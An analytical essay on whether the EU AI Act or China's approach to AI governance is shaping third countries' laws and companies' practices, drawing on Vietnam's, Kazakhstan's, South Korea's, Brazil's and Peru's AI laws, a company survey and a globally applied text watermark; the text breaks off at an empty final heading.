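# Whether the EU's AI Act or China's model of AI governance is winning in third countries

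## The two models and the argument that Europe's would spread

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. China governs AI through a set of narrower rules under the direction of the Communist Party, and it offers other governments networks and cheap AI models along with its ideas about regulation. Neither can legislate for third countries (here, every country outside the EU except China and the United States), so any influence they have there must come through trade, imitation, diplomacy or the supply of technology.

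Many people in Brussels expected Europe's AI rules to spread because its privacy law had. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) recounts that after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, California and Brazil passed privacy laws that drew on it, and companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect: EU rules spread beyond the EU through the pull of its market, without a treaty or coercion. The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules elsewhere because one standard is cheaper than several, and de jure when other governments write EU-style rules into their own law. When the EU's member governments approved the AI Act in 2024, their Council announced that the law could "set a global standard".

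### What the two sets of rules require

The AI Act is risk-based, so duties grow with the harm a system's use could cause. The Act bans a few practices outright, including social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment. High-risk systems form the next tier, and 44 of the Act's 113 articles cover them. A system usually counts as high-risk because it is used in an area such as hiring, education, credit, policing, border control, the courts or critical infrastructure. The provider must manage the system's risks, check its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. For most of these uses, the provider does this check itself, and national authorities can inspect later.

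Lighter transparency duties apply more widely. People must be told when they are talking to a machine, and certain AI-generated content must carry a disclosure. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models, the large models that developers use to build many different products. Providers must document these models. If training a model used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it, reduce the risks it finds and track serious incidents. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for most breaches, and up to €35 million or 7% for banned practices, whichever is higher in each case.

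The law binds any provider in the world whose models or systems reach users in the EU. Nagrath (2026) complains about this on behalf of US firms in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*. This legal reach is different from the Brussels effect. A Kenyan company that follows EU law when it sells software in Germany is only meeting a legal requirement. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes among legal reach, imitation by foreign legislatures, and voluntary adoption by companies. The distinction matters because only imitation and voluntary adoption change anything for people in Kenya.

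China began regulating some narrow areas of AI before the EU did. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) noted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that its regulators had moved sooner and more strictly on recommender systems, the software that picks what users see next. Under rules in force since 2022, companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion must register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, extend this duty to chatbots and similar public services that could do the same, and also require a security assessment. Providers must draw training data from lawful sources and keep output in line with "core socialist values". Bradford (2026) observes in *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial* that complying with censorship narrows the material on which Chinese firms can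 train their models. Since September 2025, services must also label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

Political control is central to China's system but is not its only aim. Bradford pointed out in an interview (*The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy*, Groupe d'études géopolitiques, 2023) that China also restricts what companies do with consumers' data, under a privacy law that follows the GDPR but makes exceptions for state surveillance. The two models therefore overlap, and a country that requires labels on synthetic video could have got the idea from either.

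China has been slower to produce a document that others could copy. The State Council, its cabinet, put a draft AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, but by the end of 2025 the legislature had passed no general AI statute. A foreign government that admires the Chinese approach has to piece it together from separate measures, several of which assume a censor with enough staff to review companies' filings. The AI Act is a single text, available in 24 official languages. Any comparison of statutes therefore favors Europe, which is a reason to consider other evidence as well.

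### Five conditions, tried on a hiring tool

Bradford argues that EU rules spread through the market when five conditions hold: a large market, the capacity to regulate it, strict rules, targets that cannot relocate to avoid regulation, and products that are hard to make in separate versions for each region. For example, an American company might sell employers in France and Kenya software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act classifies this software as high-risk.

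The company stays in the EU because the market is so large. Many of the big US technology firms earn between 20 and 25 percent of their annual revenue there, according to *Can Europe Compete with the United States and China?* (Barkin and Bradford 2026). Bradford's favourite example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who hinted that his company might stay out of the EU and took it back within days. The hiring company will probably stay for the same reason. But a start-up in Nairobi with no European customers has no such reason to follow EU rules, and if firms like that dominate the Kenyan market, the de facto effect will not occur there.

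Regulatory capacity means the expertise to write workable rules and the means to punish those who break them. The 2021 draft of the Act would have required training data "free of errors", a standard no real collection of CVs could meet, and negotiators later softened it. Enforcement is harder to judge. National authorities will have to inspect CV-ranking software that its makers have certified themselves, and they have little practice because the EU has postponed the Act's requirements for such software to December 2027, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*.

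The European rules must also be stricter than those elsewhere. Otherwise, a tool that complies in France does no more than Kenyan law already requires. They must cover the same issues as local law, too. If Kenyan law required a test of how the tool treats applicants who write in Swahili, a company could meet every European requirement and still not comply in Kenya.

Bradford calls a target inelastic if it can't move out of the regulator's reach. The vendor could move its headquarters to Singapore, but the applicants would still be in Lyon, and the Act applies wherever the system's output is used in the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung also consider how customers outside Europe would respond to higher prices. The European Commission estimated that compliance would add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17 percent.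 If Kenyan employers would switch to a cheaper rival when prices rise by that much, the vendor has a reason to sell them a different product.

Most of the disagreement is about the last condition, non-divisibility. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stripped-down version of the tool would cost €200,000 a year to maintain, and that the logging and human review in the European version add €2 to the cost of handling each applicant. With 50,000 Kenyan applicants a year, splitting the product would save the vendor only €100,000, so Kenya gets the European version. With 150,000 applicants it would save €300,000, so the vendor splits the product. In general, work the company has already paid for in Europe, such as cleaning the training data or documenting the model, costs little to extend to other countries. The company will want to drop duties that cost money with every use, and more so when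 the other market is large.

Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for a change that developers must make near the start of their work, and they expect companies to avoid it. Crum replies that AI applications are much easier to split into separate versions than social networks were, because customers can swap one model for another and developers already tailor apps to individual countries. Each side seems right about a different part of the hiring tool. Kenyan applicants would probably benefit from the better training data, but they could easily get neither the notice that software is ranking them nor the human review of the ranking.

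### What Bradford predicted, and what she has revised

Bradford's book *Digital Empires* (2023) places the Brussels effect within a larger rivalry among an American model based on trust in markets, a European one based on individual rights, and a Chinese one that serves the state. As Raustiala (2024) summarizes the book in *Democracies and Autocracies Compete to Rule the Digital World*, the United States exports its model through the private power of its companies, the EU through regulatory power, and China through "infrastructure power", which includes 5G networks and facial recognition sold abroad.

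Bradford wrote that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect" and that the AI Act had the potential to shape the technology's development globally. She expected the European model to prevail over the American one among democracies, but she also saw China's model gaining ground, particularly in the non-democratic world. She thought both a single winner and a truce unlikely. Her book is least helpful on countries that don't fit neatly into either group, such as one with an elected government that wants Chinese networks and European customers.

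The book also predates the final text of the Act, and Crum points out that it never mentions ChatGPT. Bradford herself cautioned, in an interview with Columbia's European Institute, that a European victory would be hollow if the EU could not turn its regulations into concrete market outcomes.

Bradford has since given that caveat more weight. In a newspaper essay of August 2025, she was still fairly hopeful, arguing that the American retreat from AI regulation gave China and other autocracies an opening to promote their norms but also gave Europe a chance to lead (Bradford, 2025). By March 2026, in an interview published as Capgemini Research Institute's *Navigating Tech Sovereignty in a Fractured World* (2026), she thought that Europe's regulatory leadership had passed its peak. She blamed hostility from Washington and Europe's own doubts about its competitiveness, and worried that reopening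 the Act so soon would send mixed signals to governments that were looking to Brussels as they drafted their own laws. She also said that all the big powers were converging on the state-driven model, by which she meant subsidies, export controls and a push for technological sovereignty. Convergence on these policies does not mean that any country has copied China's rules on chatbots.

Bradford said in the interview that companies used to adopt the toughest standard everywhere to keep things simple, but that doing so now might get them punished somewhere else. Her theory depended on the assumption that a firm that satisfied the strictest regulator would satisfy all the others. That assumption looks weakest for online speech, where American and European demands can contradict each other. It should be more reliable for hiring tools, since a government seems unlikely to penalise a vendor for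 keeping good records.

In her French essay of spring 2026, Bradford writes that if the EU really applies the Act, developers could still extend its rules to the systems they sell worldwide, to avoid training separate ones for separate markets. The Brussels effect predicted in 2023 now depends on a political decision that Europe has put off.

### The forecast of 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung made the most detailed early forecast. They worked from the Commission's draft of April 2021 and published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. Their report is more useful now than a general prediction would be because they asked which parts of the law would spread and how.

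They thought a de facto effect particularly likely for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, some legal software and certain tools that sort people by biometric traits. They thought it possible for hiring tools, especially if customers came to see EU compliance as a mark of quality. They expected the requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to spread. They thought an effect less likely for credit scoring and government systems, which makers already adapt to each country, and expected the bans to have very little effect abroad, since a company can sell a banned product where it is legal. High-risk systems made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market, so most AI products would have been unaffected even if all the requirements for those systems had spread.

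They described four ways the Act could influence foreign laws. A government might copy the Act because it looks well made. The EU might promote its approach in international bodies, especially those that set technical standards. Multinationals already bound by EU rules might lobby for the same rules at home, so that local rivals face the same costs. And the EU might require countries to adopt similar laws in exchange for access to trade. They considered copying most plausible in smaller countries that trade heavily with Europe and have no large AI companies to object.

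They thought a comparable "Beijing effect" was less likely, because companies already make special versions of their products for China, so Chinese rules tend to stay there. They allowed for exceptions in the exports of Chinese firms and in the laws of governments that share the Communist Party's aims. The exports matter more now that developers around the world build on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

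Any verdict on the forecast should be cautious for two reasons. Siegmann and Anderljung counted every kind of diffusion from the EU as a Brussels effect, whether or not market forces caused it, so a law that a Latin American ministry copied out of admiration would prove them right but provide little evidence for Bradford's market mechanism. They were also judging a draft with no chapter on general-purpose models, although they foresaw that lawmakers might add one and that such models could spread EU requirements abroad.

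### Three objections

Unlike most sceptics, Almada and Radu (2024) worry that the Act might succeed. As Crum reports their argument, the Act sets out to protect fundamental rights but uses the much more limited template of product-safety law. The EU's members have given it no general power to legislate on rights, so it used its power over the internal market, where it has decades of practice in regulating goods. Product-safety law treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. That works for a machine that might crush a hand, but it works badly for a hiring tool that marks women down slightly at each of a thousand employers, because no single decision looks severe even though the total harm is large. A country that copies the Act could therefore end up with certificates that reassure the public but protect few people, which Almada and Radu call the Brussels side effect.

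The best answer is that other countries do not have to work within the EU's constraints. A national parliament can put a right to an explanation, or a right to sue, in the same statute as the risk tiers. Inside the EU, the Act works alongside the GDPR and a charter of rights, and many third countries have privacy laws and constitutions that serve the same purpose. This answer is weakest for governments with few technical staff, which are also the most tempted to copy the text whole. The danger is real, but it depends on what a country adds to the Act or already has in its own law.

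Crum doubts that there will be a single rule-setter. He borrows the idea of experimentalist governance from the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, in which several jurisdictions face the same problem, none knows the best solution, and they watch one another and copy selectively. He argues that AI fits this description because its risks are so uncertain and because companies themselves want regulation that makes customers trust their products. The Act fits too, since it mostly prescribes procedures and leaves the standards for later. He even finds two rival strategies within the Act. National authorities are in charge of high-risk systems and a central AI Office is in charge of general-purpose models, an arrangement few countries would copy in full.

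Some evidence suggests that the EU also borrows from other countries' rules. According to ODI's *Bye-bye Brussels Effect. Hello, Beijing Effect!*, the EU's proposed KIDS Act, on children's use of online platforms, draws more on Australia's access bans and China's restrictions on minors than on Europe's practice of legislating first. The proposal is not about AI as such, so it shows only that the EU is willing to learn from other countries.

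A defender of Bradford could reply that countries rarely learn equally from one another. If twenty countries take their list of high-risk uses from the AI Act and the EU takes one idea from each of two others, all of them have learned something, but Europe has still set most of the terms. Crum himself places the two theories on one spectrum. His case about markets is also stronger for applications than for the largest general-purpose models, which few companies can afford to train even once. Still, his account makes the testable prediction that foreign laws will combine pieces from several places, with no dominant source.

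The remaining complaint is that dividing the world among three empires treats countries such as Brazil and India as territory. It also makes the empires look more consistent than they are. Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, notes that the supposedly hands-off United States gave two counterexamples in 2024. Congress moved against TikTok because of its Chinese ownership, and a month later Colorado passed one of the country's first comprehensive AI laws. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank hostile to EU digital rules, makes a more political version of the complaint. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls the export of those rules "regulatory imperialism" and urges poorer countries to write flexible rules of their own.

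Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, offers the best defence of the map. He grants that power is more widely spread than it was, but argues that the three still set the pace and define the boundaries within which others regulate. That seems right as a description of what is on offer, but we can't infer from it what any country will choose. Bradford herself cites India, which keeps some data at home and promotes its own start-ups. A fair comparison must therefore allow for a third result, in which a country borrows selectively from both models or from neither.

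### What would count as winning

"Winning" can mean at least three things here, and each needs its own evidence.

One test of each model's influence is the content of national laws. Risk tiers combined with conformity assessments suggest EU influence, while registration with a content regulator or a security review before launch suggests Chinese influence. Labeling requirements for AI-generated images are not evidence of either. Anyone can compare a statute such as Vietnam's AI law with the AI Act clause by clause, but a bill that never passes or a law that no one enforces should count for much less.

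Another kind of evidence is what companies do where no law compels them. If a vendor of hiring software gives applicants in Nairobi the same notice and human review as applicants in Lyon, that is the Brussels effect in Bradford's strict sense. Neither compliance inside the EU nor a feature the company would have built anyway is evidence of this effect.

The last test is whose networks and data centres governments use, whose AI models their civil servants build on, and whose agreements and standards bodies they join. China has put much of its effort abroad into these areas, and a comparison of legal texts would miss nearly all of it. A ministry may choose a Chinese model only because it is cheap, so its choice does not necessarily show support for China's approach to governance. Even so, such choices can outlast the government that made them, because replacing a national network takes years,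 far longer than amending a statute.

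## What national AI laws took from Europe and from China

Vietnam, Kazakhstan and South Korea have general AI laws in force. Peru has a short law from 2023 and a much fuller regulation from 2025, and Brazil's Senate approved a long bill in December 2024. The first six features in the table are typical of the AI Act. People tend to associate the other three with China.

| | Risk tiers | Closed list of bans | Conformity assessment | Fines tied to turnover | Independent supervisor | Remedies for individuals | Notice to a ministry | Broad content or security bans | Role for security agencies |
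|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Three | No | Yes | Not in the law | No | Compensation | Yes | Yes | Through other laws |
| Kazakhstan | Three | Partly | Voluntary audit | Not in the law | No | Explanation, with gaps | No | Yes | No |
| South Korea | One stricter tier | No bans | No | No | No | Explanation, where feasible | For the largest models | No | No |
| Brazil (Senate bill) | Banned and high-risk | Yes | Impact assessment instead | Yes | Yes | Explanation, challenge, human review | No | No | No |
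| Peru | Banned and high-risk | Yes | No | No | No | Limited | No | No | No |

A match with either model is only weak evidence of copying, because several of these features have more than one possible source. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommended systematic risk management for AI in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. China's interim measures on generative AI also call for supervision by category and grade. Vietnam defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the EU, which took most of its wording from the OECD. The AI Act makes providers enter most high-risk systems in a database, so a government that requires notice of such systems before they are used isn't necessarily imitating China. Better evidence would be a detail so specific that two drafters would be unlikely to arrive at it separately.

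### Vietnam's law and the draft before it

Vietnam's draft of October 2025, *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (National Assembly of Vietnam, 2025), shared many details with the EU's AI Act. It had a tier of "unacceptable" risk and banned social scoring. It also banned large face-recognition databases built by untargeted collection of images from the internet or surveillance cameras, one of the more unusual entries on the EU's list of banned practices.

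Its rules for general-purpose models closely follow the AI Act. Providers would have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and inform the companies that build on their models. A model trained with more computing power than a set threshold would have counted as posing systemic risk, though its provider could have disputed this. Providers of such models would have had to run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. Open-source models would have had a partial exemption, as they do in Europe.

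Vietnam's National Assembly passed the law on 10 December 2025, according to MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance*. The version it passed no longer had the unacceptable-risk tier, the bans on social scoring and face-scraping, any rules for general-purpose models, or the right of people affected by a high-risk system to ask for an explanation of its decision. A law firm's summary, Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, still describes much of the law as lifted from the AI Act, which is accurate for its rules on high-risk systems.

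Vietnam's AI law requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data, keep technical files and logs, and design for human oversight, according to the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It lists these duties in nearly the same order as the AI Act. Conformity assessment also works as it does in Europe, where an outside body certifies some systems and providers can assess the rest themselves. Self-assessment is the norm in Europe too, so MediaLaws exaggerates the difference when it contrasts Vietnam's light procedure with the outside checks the EU demands.

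The filing requirements in Vietnam's law look less European. A provider classifies its own system as high, medium or low risk, and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before putting a high- or medium-risk system into use. Under a government decree of April 2026, the provider files a declaration on a national portal, which automatically issues an identification code, and the provider generally need not hand over source code or model parameters, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). This is much less demanding than China's security assessment for public chatbots. The portal had not yet opened in early June.

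Vietnam's Prime Minister decides which systems count as high-risk. His June 2026 list has 46 entries, 31 of them on transport, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026). The list omits software that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act treats as high-risk, and has no categories for policing or border control. Only listed systems carry the high-risk duties, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), so an employer in Hanoi can use software to rank applicants without meeting those duties.

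Seven entries, however, concern ethnic affairs and religion, including systems that suspend benefits on suspicion of fraud or infer a person's religion for administrative purposes. The AI Act has no such heading, and these entries restrain officials more than companies. But many entries on the list apply only where nobody meaningfully reviews the system's output, so agencies have an incentive to argue that a clerk's signature counts as meaningful review.

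The bans in Vietnam's AI law are much vaguer than Europe's. The law prohibits using AI for anything already illegal, and bans creating or spreading falsified content that could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety. *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026) describes a case that suggests how officials might use the law. In December 2025 a Vietnamese court sentenced the Berlin-based journalist Le Trung Khoa in absentia to 17 years in prison over posts about the government, and the indictment cited deepfakes of party and government leaders. Under the new law, an AI company that had failed to label such deepfakes could be liable too.

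According to MediaLaws, 17 of the 35 articles in Vietnam's law leave details to the government, including the articles on risk tiers, conformity assessment and penalties. The AI Act also leaves many details to be settled later, and the Commission can amend its list of high-risk uses, but the European Parliament or the Council can block the amendment. In Vietnam the executive writes the list, supervises companies and sets the fines.

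Vietnam's law gives individuals a right to compensation that the AI Act does not. If a high-risk system causes damage, its deployer must normally compensate the victim even if everyone followed the rules, and can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. This right covers only systems on the Prime Minister's list, so a rejected job applicant could not use it.

### Whether the state-centred parts came from China

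There is little evidence for crediting China with everything in Vietnam's law that does not look European. When Tran Van Son, an official under the science ministry, presented the law, he compared it with South Korea's on safety and with Japan's on development. His choice of examples is weak evidence, because Vietnam's quarrels with China in the South China Sea would give an official reasons not to advertise a Chinese source. Vietnamese scholars do know the Chinese rules. Ngô's *Công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo* reviews them beside European, British and American ones as material that Vietnam could consult.

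Vietnam's own legislative practice explains most of the remaining resemblance to China's rules. Vietnamese statutes usually state general principles and leave the detailed rules to the government, as Le notes. The Cybersecurity Law already made anti-state content illegal, so the drafters of the AI law only had to refer to acts that other laws prohibit. Vietnam first passed that Cybersecurity Law in 2018, soon after China's took effect, and both require companies to keep some data inside the country. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from earlier borrowing unrelated to AI.

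The October draft banned AI meant to oppose the Vietnamese state and gave a named role to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Both provisions disappeared before the vote, along with much of the European material. Drafters working from a Chinese template would probably have kept the two provisions, so their removal also suggests that Vietnam's drafters were not using one. The ministry still has influence, though. It drafted the 2025 data protection law, and according to MediaLaws, it oversees the datasets that ministries and local governments build to carry out the AI law.

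Vietnam's AI law omits two of China's more unusual rules, the filing of algorithms that could sway public opinion and the requirement that chatbots reflect official values, although it mentions the country's cultural values as a general principle. These omissions make borrowing from China harder to show. A later decree that required filing on similar grounds, or drafting papers that cited the Chinese measures, would strengthen the case. For now, the most likely explanation for the similar powers in the two countries' laws is that their communist parties had similar worries and arrived at those powers independently.

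### Kazakhstan, and what the two laws do to the predictions

Kazakhstan's president signed its AI law on 17 November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026, according to EY's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its bans resemble the EU's more closely than Vietnam's do. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025, English translation) prohibits manipulative techniques, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, discriminatory sorting by biometric data, and reading people's emotions without consent. But other laws can authorise social scoring and emotion recognition, and the list also bans any AI output that Kazakh law prohibits.

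Kazakhstan's three tiers are less like the EU's than they appear. The law sorts systems by what would happen if they broke down or stopped, not by the harm their use could cause, and refers owners to the general rules for classifying information technology. Under this definition, a hiring tool that ran perfectly while rejecting every woman would not be high-risk. The law also doesn't require anyone to assess a high-risk system before its release. The owner needs an audit only to get the system onto a government list of "trusted" systems.

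Users can ask for an explanation of results that affect them, but the company's user agreement sets some of the terms. The law defines a user as someone who uses the system for a task, which fits a recruiter better than a job applicant.

Bradford expected China's model to gain ground particularly among non-democracies. Two of them have written AI laws that largely use European terms, so a country's type of government is a poor guide to the form of its statute, though a better one to who holds power under it. Both countries put the executive in charge of supervision and have no independent body to question how the state uses AI. Bradford was right about the appeal of state control but seems to have underestimated how easily a government could combine it with European risk tiers.

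The two laws are also poor evidence for Almada and Radu's Brussels side effect. Almada and Radu traced that effect to the Act's product-safety design, so even a faithful copy would produce it, but the governments of Vietnam and Kazakhstan weakened the template themselves. A faithful copy would have helped people in both countries. It would have required Vietnam to treat hiring software as high-risk and keep the right to an explanation that was in its own draft, and Kazakhstan to measure risk by harm to people. Kazakhstan's list of trusted systems comes closest to what Almada and Radu feared, since it may reassure the public based on an information-systems audit with a few extra checks.

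### The democracies

South Korea's act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, resembles the EU's in placing extra duties on AI used in sensitive areas, although the news agency AJP reported that its approach "diverges sharply from Brussels". The act lists "high-impact" areas such as the assessment of schoolchildren, and the government can add others that significantly affect life, safety or basic rights, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Companies that use such AI must tell people in advance and manage its risks.

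Korea's sanctions are far lighter than the EU's. Korea bans no category of AI, and a company that fails to give the required notice faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. That is a tiny fraction of the AI Act's maximum. Korea also doesn't require a conformity assessment. Its act instead gives priority to high-impact systems that have been through an impact assessment, which matters mainly to companies selling to the government. Large foreign companies must appoint a local agent, and one of the triggers is an average of more than a million daily users in Korea, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

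The AI laws of South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan also include industrial policy, which the EU mostly kept out of the Act. Korea's act supports data centres, training data and start-ups, according to the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration. Vietnam is setting up a national AI development fund and offers small companies vouchers for computing power. Kazakhstan has a state platform where developers can train and test models. China also subsidises AI, but South Korea's and Japan's laws were closer precedents for Vietnam's.

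Brazil's bill is the closest to the AI Act among the democracies. The Senate's text bans systems of "excessive" risk and lists high-risk uses. It allows fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of a company's turnover in Brazil, and gives the data protection authority the central role in supervision. It also lets people affected by high-risk systems demand an explanation, contest a decision and ask for human review. This combination of risk tiers and individual rights shows how a country could borrow the European tiers without the Brussels side effect. After the Senate vote, the bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, which formed a special committee on it in 2025.

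Peru went further towards binding rules but attracted much less attention. Its 2025 regulation bans certain uses of AI, such as mass surveillance without a legal basis, and treats its use in hiring and credit decisions as high-risk. A digital secretariat in the prime minister's office supervises the rules, so oversight is hardly independent, and the regulation has no fines based on turnover.

Other governments have not adopted a law like the EU's AI Act. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which included duties for "high-impact" systems and large fines, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Japan passed an AI law a few months later that promotes research and use and contains no fines. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and adjust existing laws where necessary, rather than write a Swiss version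 of the AI Act.

Switzerland fits poorly with Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast that small countries dependent on European trade would be the most likely to copy the AI Act. Swiss exporters have to follow the Act when they sell in the EU, whatever their own parliament does, so a Swiss copy would mostly add costs for firms that sell at home.

Bologa's survey for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, found few countries copying the AI Act, but it came before Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed their laws. Those laws are two substantial additions to the group, although neither is a full copy, and Vietnam's moved further from the AI Act as it neared a vote.

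### Why governments copy, trim or decline

MediaLaws suggests that Vietnam wanted to look like a reliable partner under its free trade agreement with the EU. The October draft lends this some support, because it had an article on recognising foreign conformity assessments, which can spare exporters a second round of testing if both sides agree to it. The final law only encourages such recognition in general terms. Trade with Europe may have mattered less to the drafters by then, or they may have run out of time.

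Haste probably explains more, since Le reports that Vietnam drafted its law in three months, and the AI Act was a finished text covering almost everything a ministry might want to regulate. Copying first and cutting later would produce the sequence seen in the two versions. The drafters had a reason to cut because local technology companies complained that the high-risk rules could delay their products and burden start-ups. The law now provides small firms with free model documents and help with the cost of assessments.

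ITIF and its Center for Data Innovation accuse the EU of "regulatory imperialism", largely because of this problem of cost. They argue that poorer countries adopt rules made for rich ones and hold back their own industries. The worry about capacity is reasonable, because Vietnam needs qualified assessors and inspectors before its certificates can mean much. But "imperialism" implies compulsion, and Vietnam dropped the European rules on general-purpose models without any visible penalty from Brussels. ITIF itself also gives foreign legislators detailed advice. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) urges South Korea's National Assembly to narrow the act's definitions and loosen its regulatory triggers.

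Pressure from the United States is more openly coercive. In July 2025 it opened a trade investigation of Brazil that covered digital trade, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. In November South Korea promised that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies. These disputes were mainly about online platforms, payments and taxes, so their effect on AI laws is hard to isolate.

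Vietnam's cuts suited American companies, which would have borne much of the burden of the rules on general-purpose models. But a trade group representing Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta warned that Vietnam's timetable could deter companies from entering the market. South Korea brought its act into force on schedule, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year.

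## Whether companies apply the AI Act outside Europe

Companies outside the EU can follow the AI Act's rules even if their own countries have not adopted them. The broadest attempt to count companies that cite such rules is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 mostly large companies and more than 100,000 data points. Only 13% of the companies said they followed a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% named the AI Act and 12% named the voluntary framework of NIST, the US standards agency. According to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, the Foundation also calculated that 47% of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU.

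These are percentages of percentages, and multiplying them out makes the effect look much smaller. About 205 companies, or 7% of the sample, cite the Act at all, and about 96 of those are outside the EU. (One page of the study puts the share of companies with a framework at 28.7%, but it also says that nearly nine in ten have none, so 13% must be the intended figure.)

North American companies make up just under 40% of the non-EU companies that cite the Act, or about 38 companies. British, Swiss, Norwegian and other European companies account for around 24%, and Asian companies for roughly 28%, or about 27 of the 1,279 Asian companies in the sample. That leaves perhaps eight in Latin America, Africa and Australasia combined, out of 291 in the sample. Hajdari describes the 28% as the share of Asian companies that cite the Act, but 28% of 1,279 would be more companies than cite it worldwide.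 Information technology companies make up nearly 40% of the non-EU group, and communications and finance companies another 29%. The study groups Chinese companies with the rest of Asia, so it doesn't show how many of them cite the Act. It also includes only 48 African companies, and a start-up in Nairobi would not appear because the Foundation favoured companies with high market values and many employees.

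The Foundation had a language model read companies' public documents and record only explicit statements. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could then correct their entries. The count therefore misses firms that follow the Act without saying so, and includes firms that mention it to reassure investors. There is less evidence of what companies do in practice. Only 12.4% of the whole sample reported a policy on human oversight of AI. Hajdari reports that even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four check whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

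Many of the non-EU companies may also cite the Act only because they sell in Europe and have to obey it there, although Hajdari opens the article by saying that they have no legal obligation to follow it. The Foundation found the effect "concentrated where market incentives to align are strongest", as we'd also expect if most of these companies were preparing to comply in Europe. Better evidence of a de facto effect has to come from the companies' products.

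### A watermark that applies worldwide

The clearest example is a change that Anthropic, an American AI developer, made to its Claude models. Since 2 August 2026 the Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Claude writes roughly one word at a time, and often several next words would do equally well. Normally a random number determines which one it uses. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a secret key, combined with the preceding few words, now determines this instead. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone who has the key can test whether a long enough passage fits the pattern it produces.

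Anthropic says it introduced the watermark to comply with the AI Act and applies it globally because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region". By December it had extended the watermark to many older models, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. A student in Nairobi who asks Claude for an essay therefore gets text that is watermarked because of European law. This is a de facto effect in Bradford's strict sense, and it depends on her condition of non-divisibility.

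It is also an easy case because the watermark adds no words and doesn't raise the price, so Anthropic saves little by leaving it out in Kenya. The word "yet" suggests that the company might still leave it out there if it finds a reliable way to do so. Kenyans get less out of the mark than Europeans do. Anyone can check an image file with a free tool, but Anthropic offers the text detector only to selected organisations. Its examples include regulators, media and fact-checkers without specifying a region, but the only civil society groups it mentions are "EU civil society groups", so a campaign group in Nairobi may struggle to get access.

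The evidence from other developers is weaker. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI's marking still focused on images and audio. Meta also promised to follow the EU's guidance on marking, but according to Reinisch's *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026), it had announced its own approach to labelling AI-generated content in February 2024. That was before the Act entered into force, so Meta might well have labelled content anyway. China has its own labelling requirement, in force since 2025, so a company active in both markets has two reasons to add labels.

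Amy Worley, a data protection consultant, told Axios that the Act's transparency notices had already spread (*Europe's AI Act gets real*, 2026), but she gave no count of companies or countries. Her account fits an early forecast in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that disclosure duties would spread further than the rules for high-risk systems built for local use.

Some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times. Clear examples of companies making EU-only versions or withholding features from Europe because of the AI Act are hard to find. Their absence may mean little, because the duties most likely to make a company split its product, such as human review of individual decisions, don't apply yet.

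### Which developers have signed up

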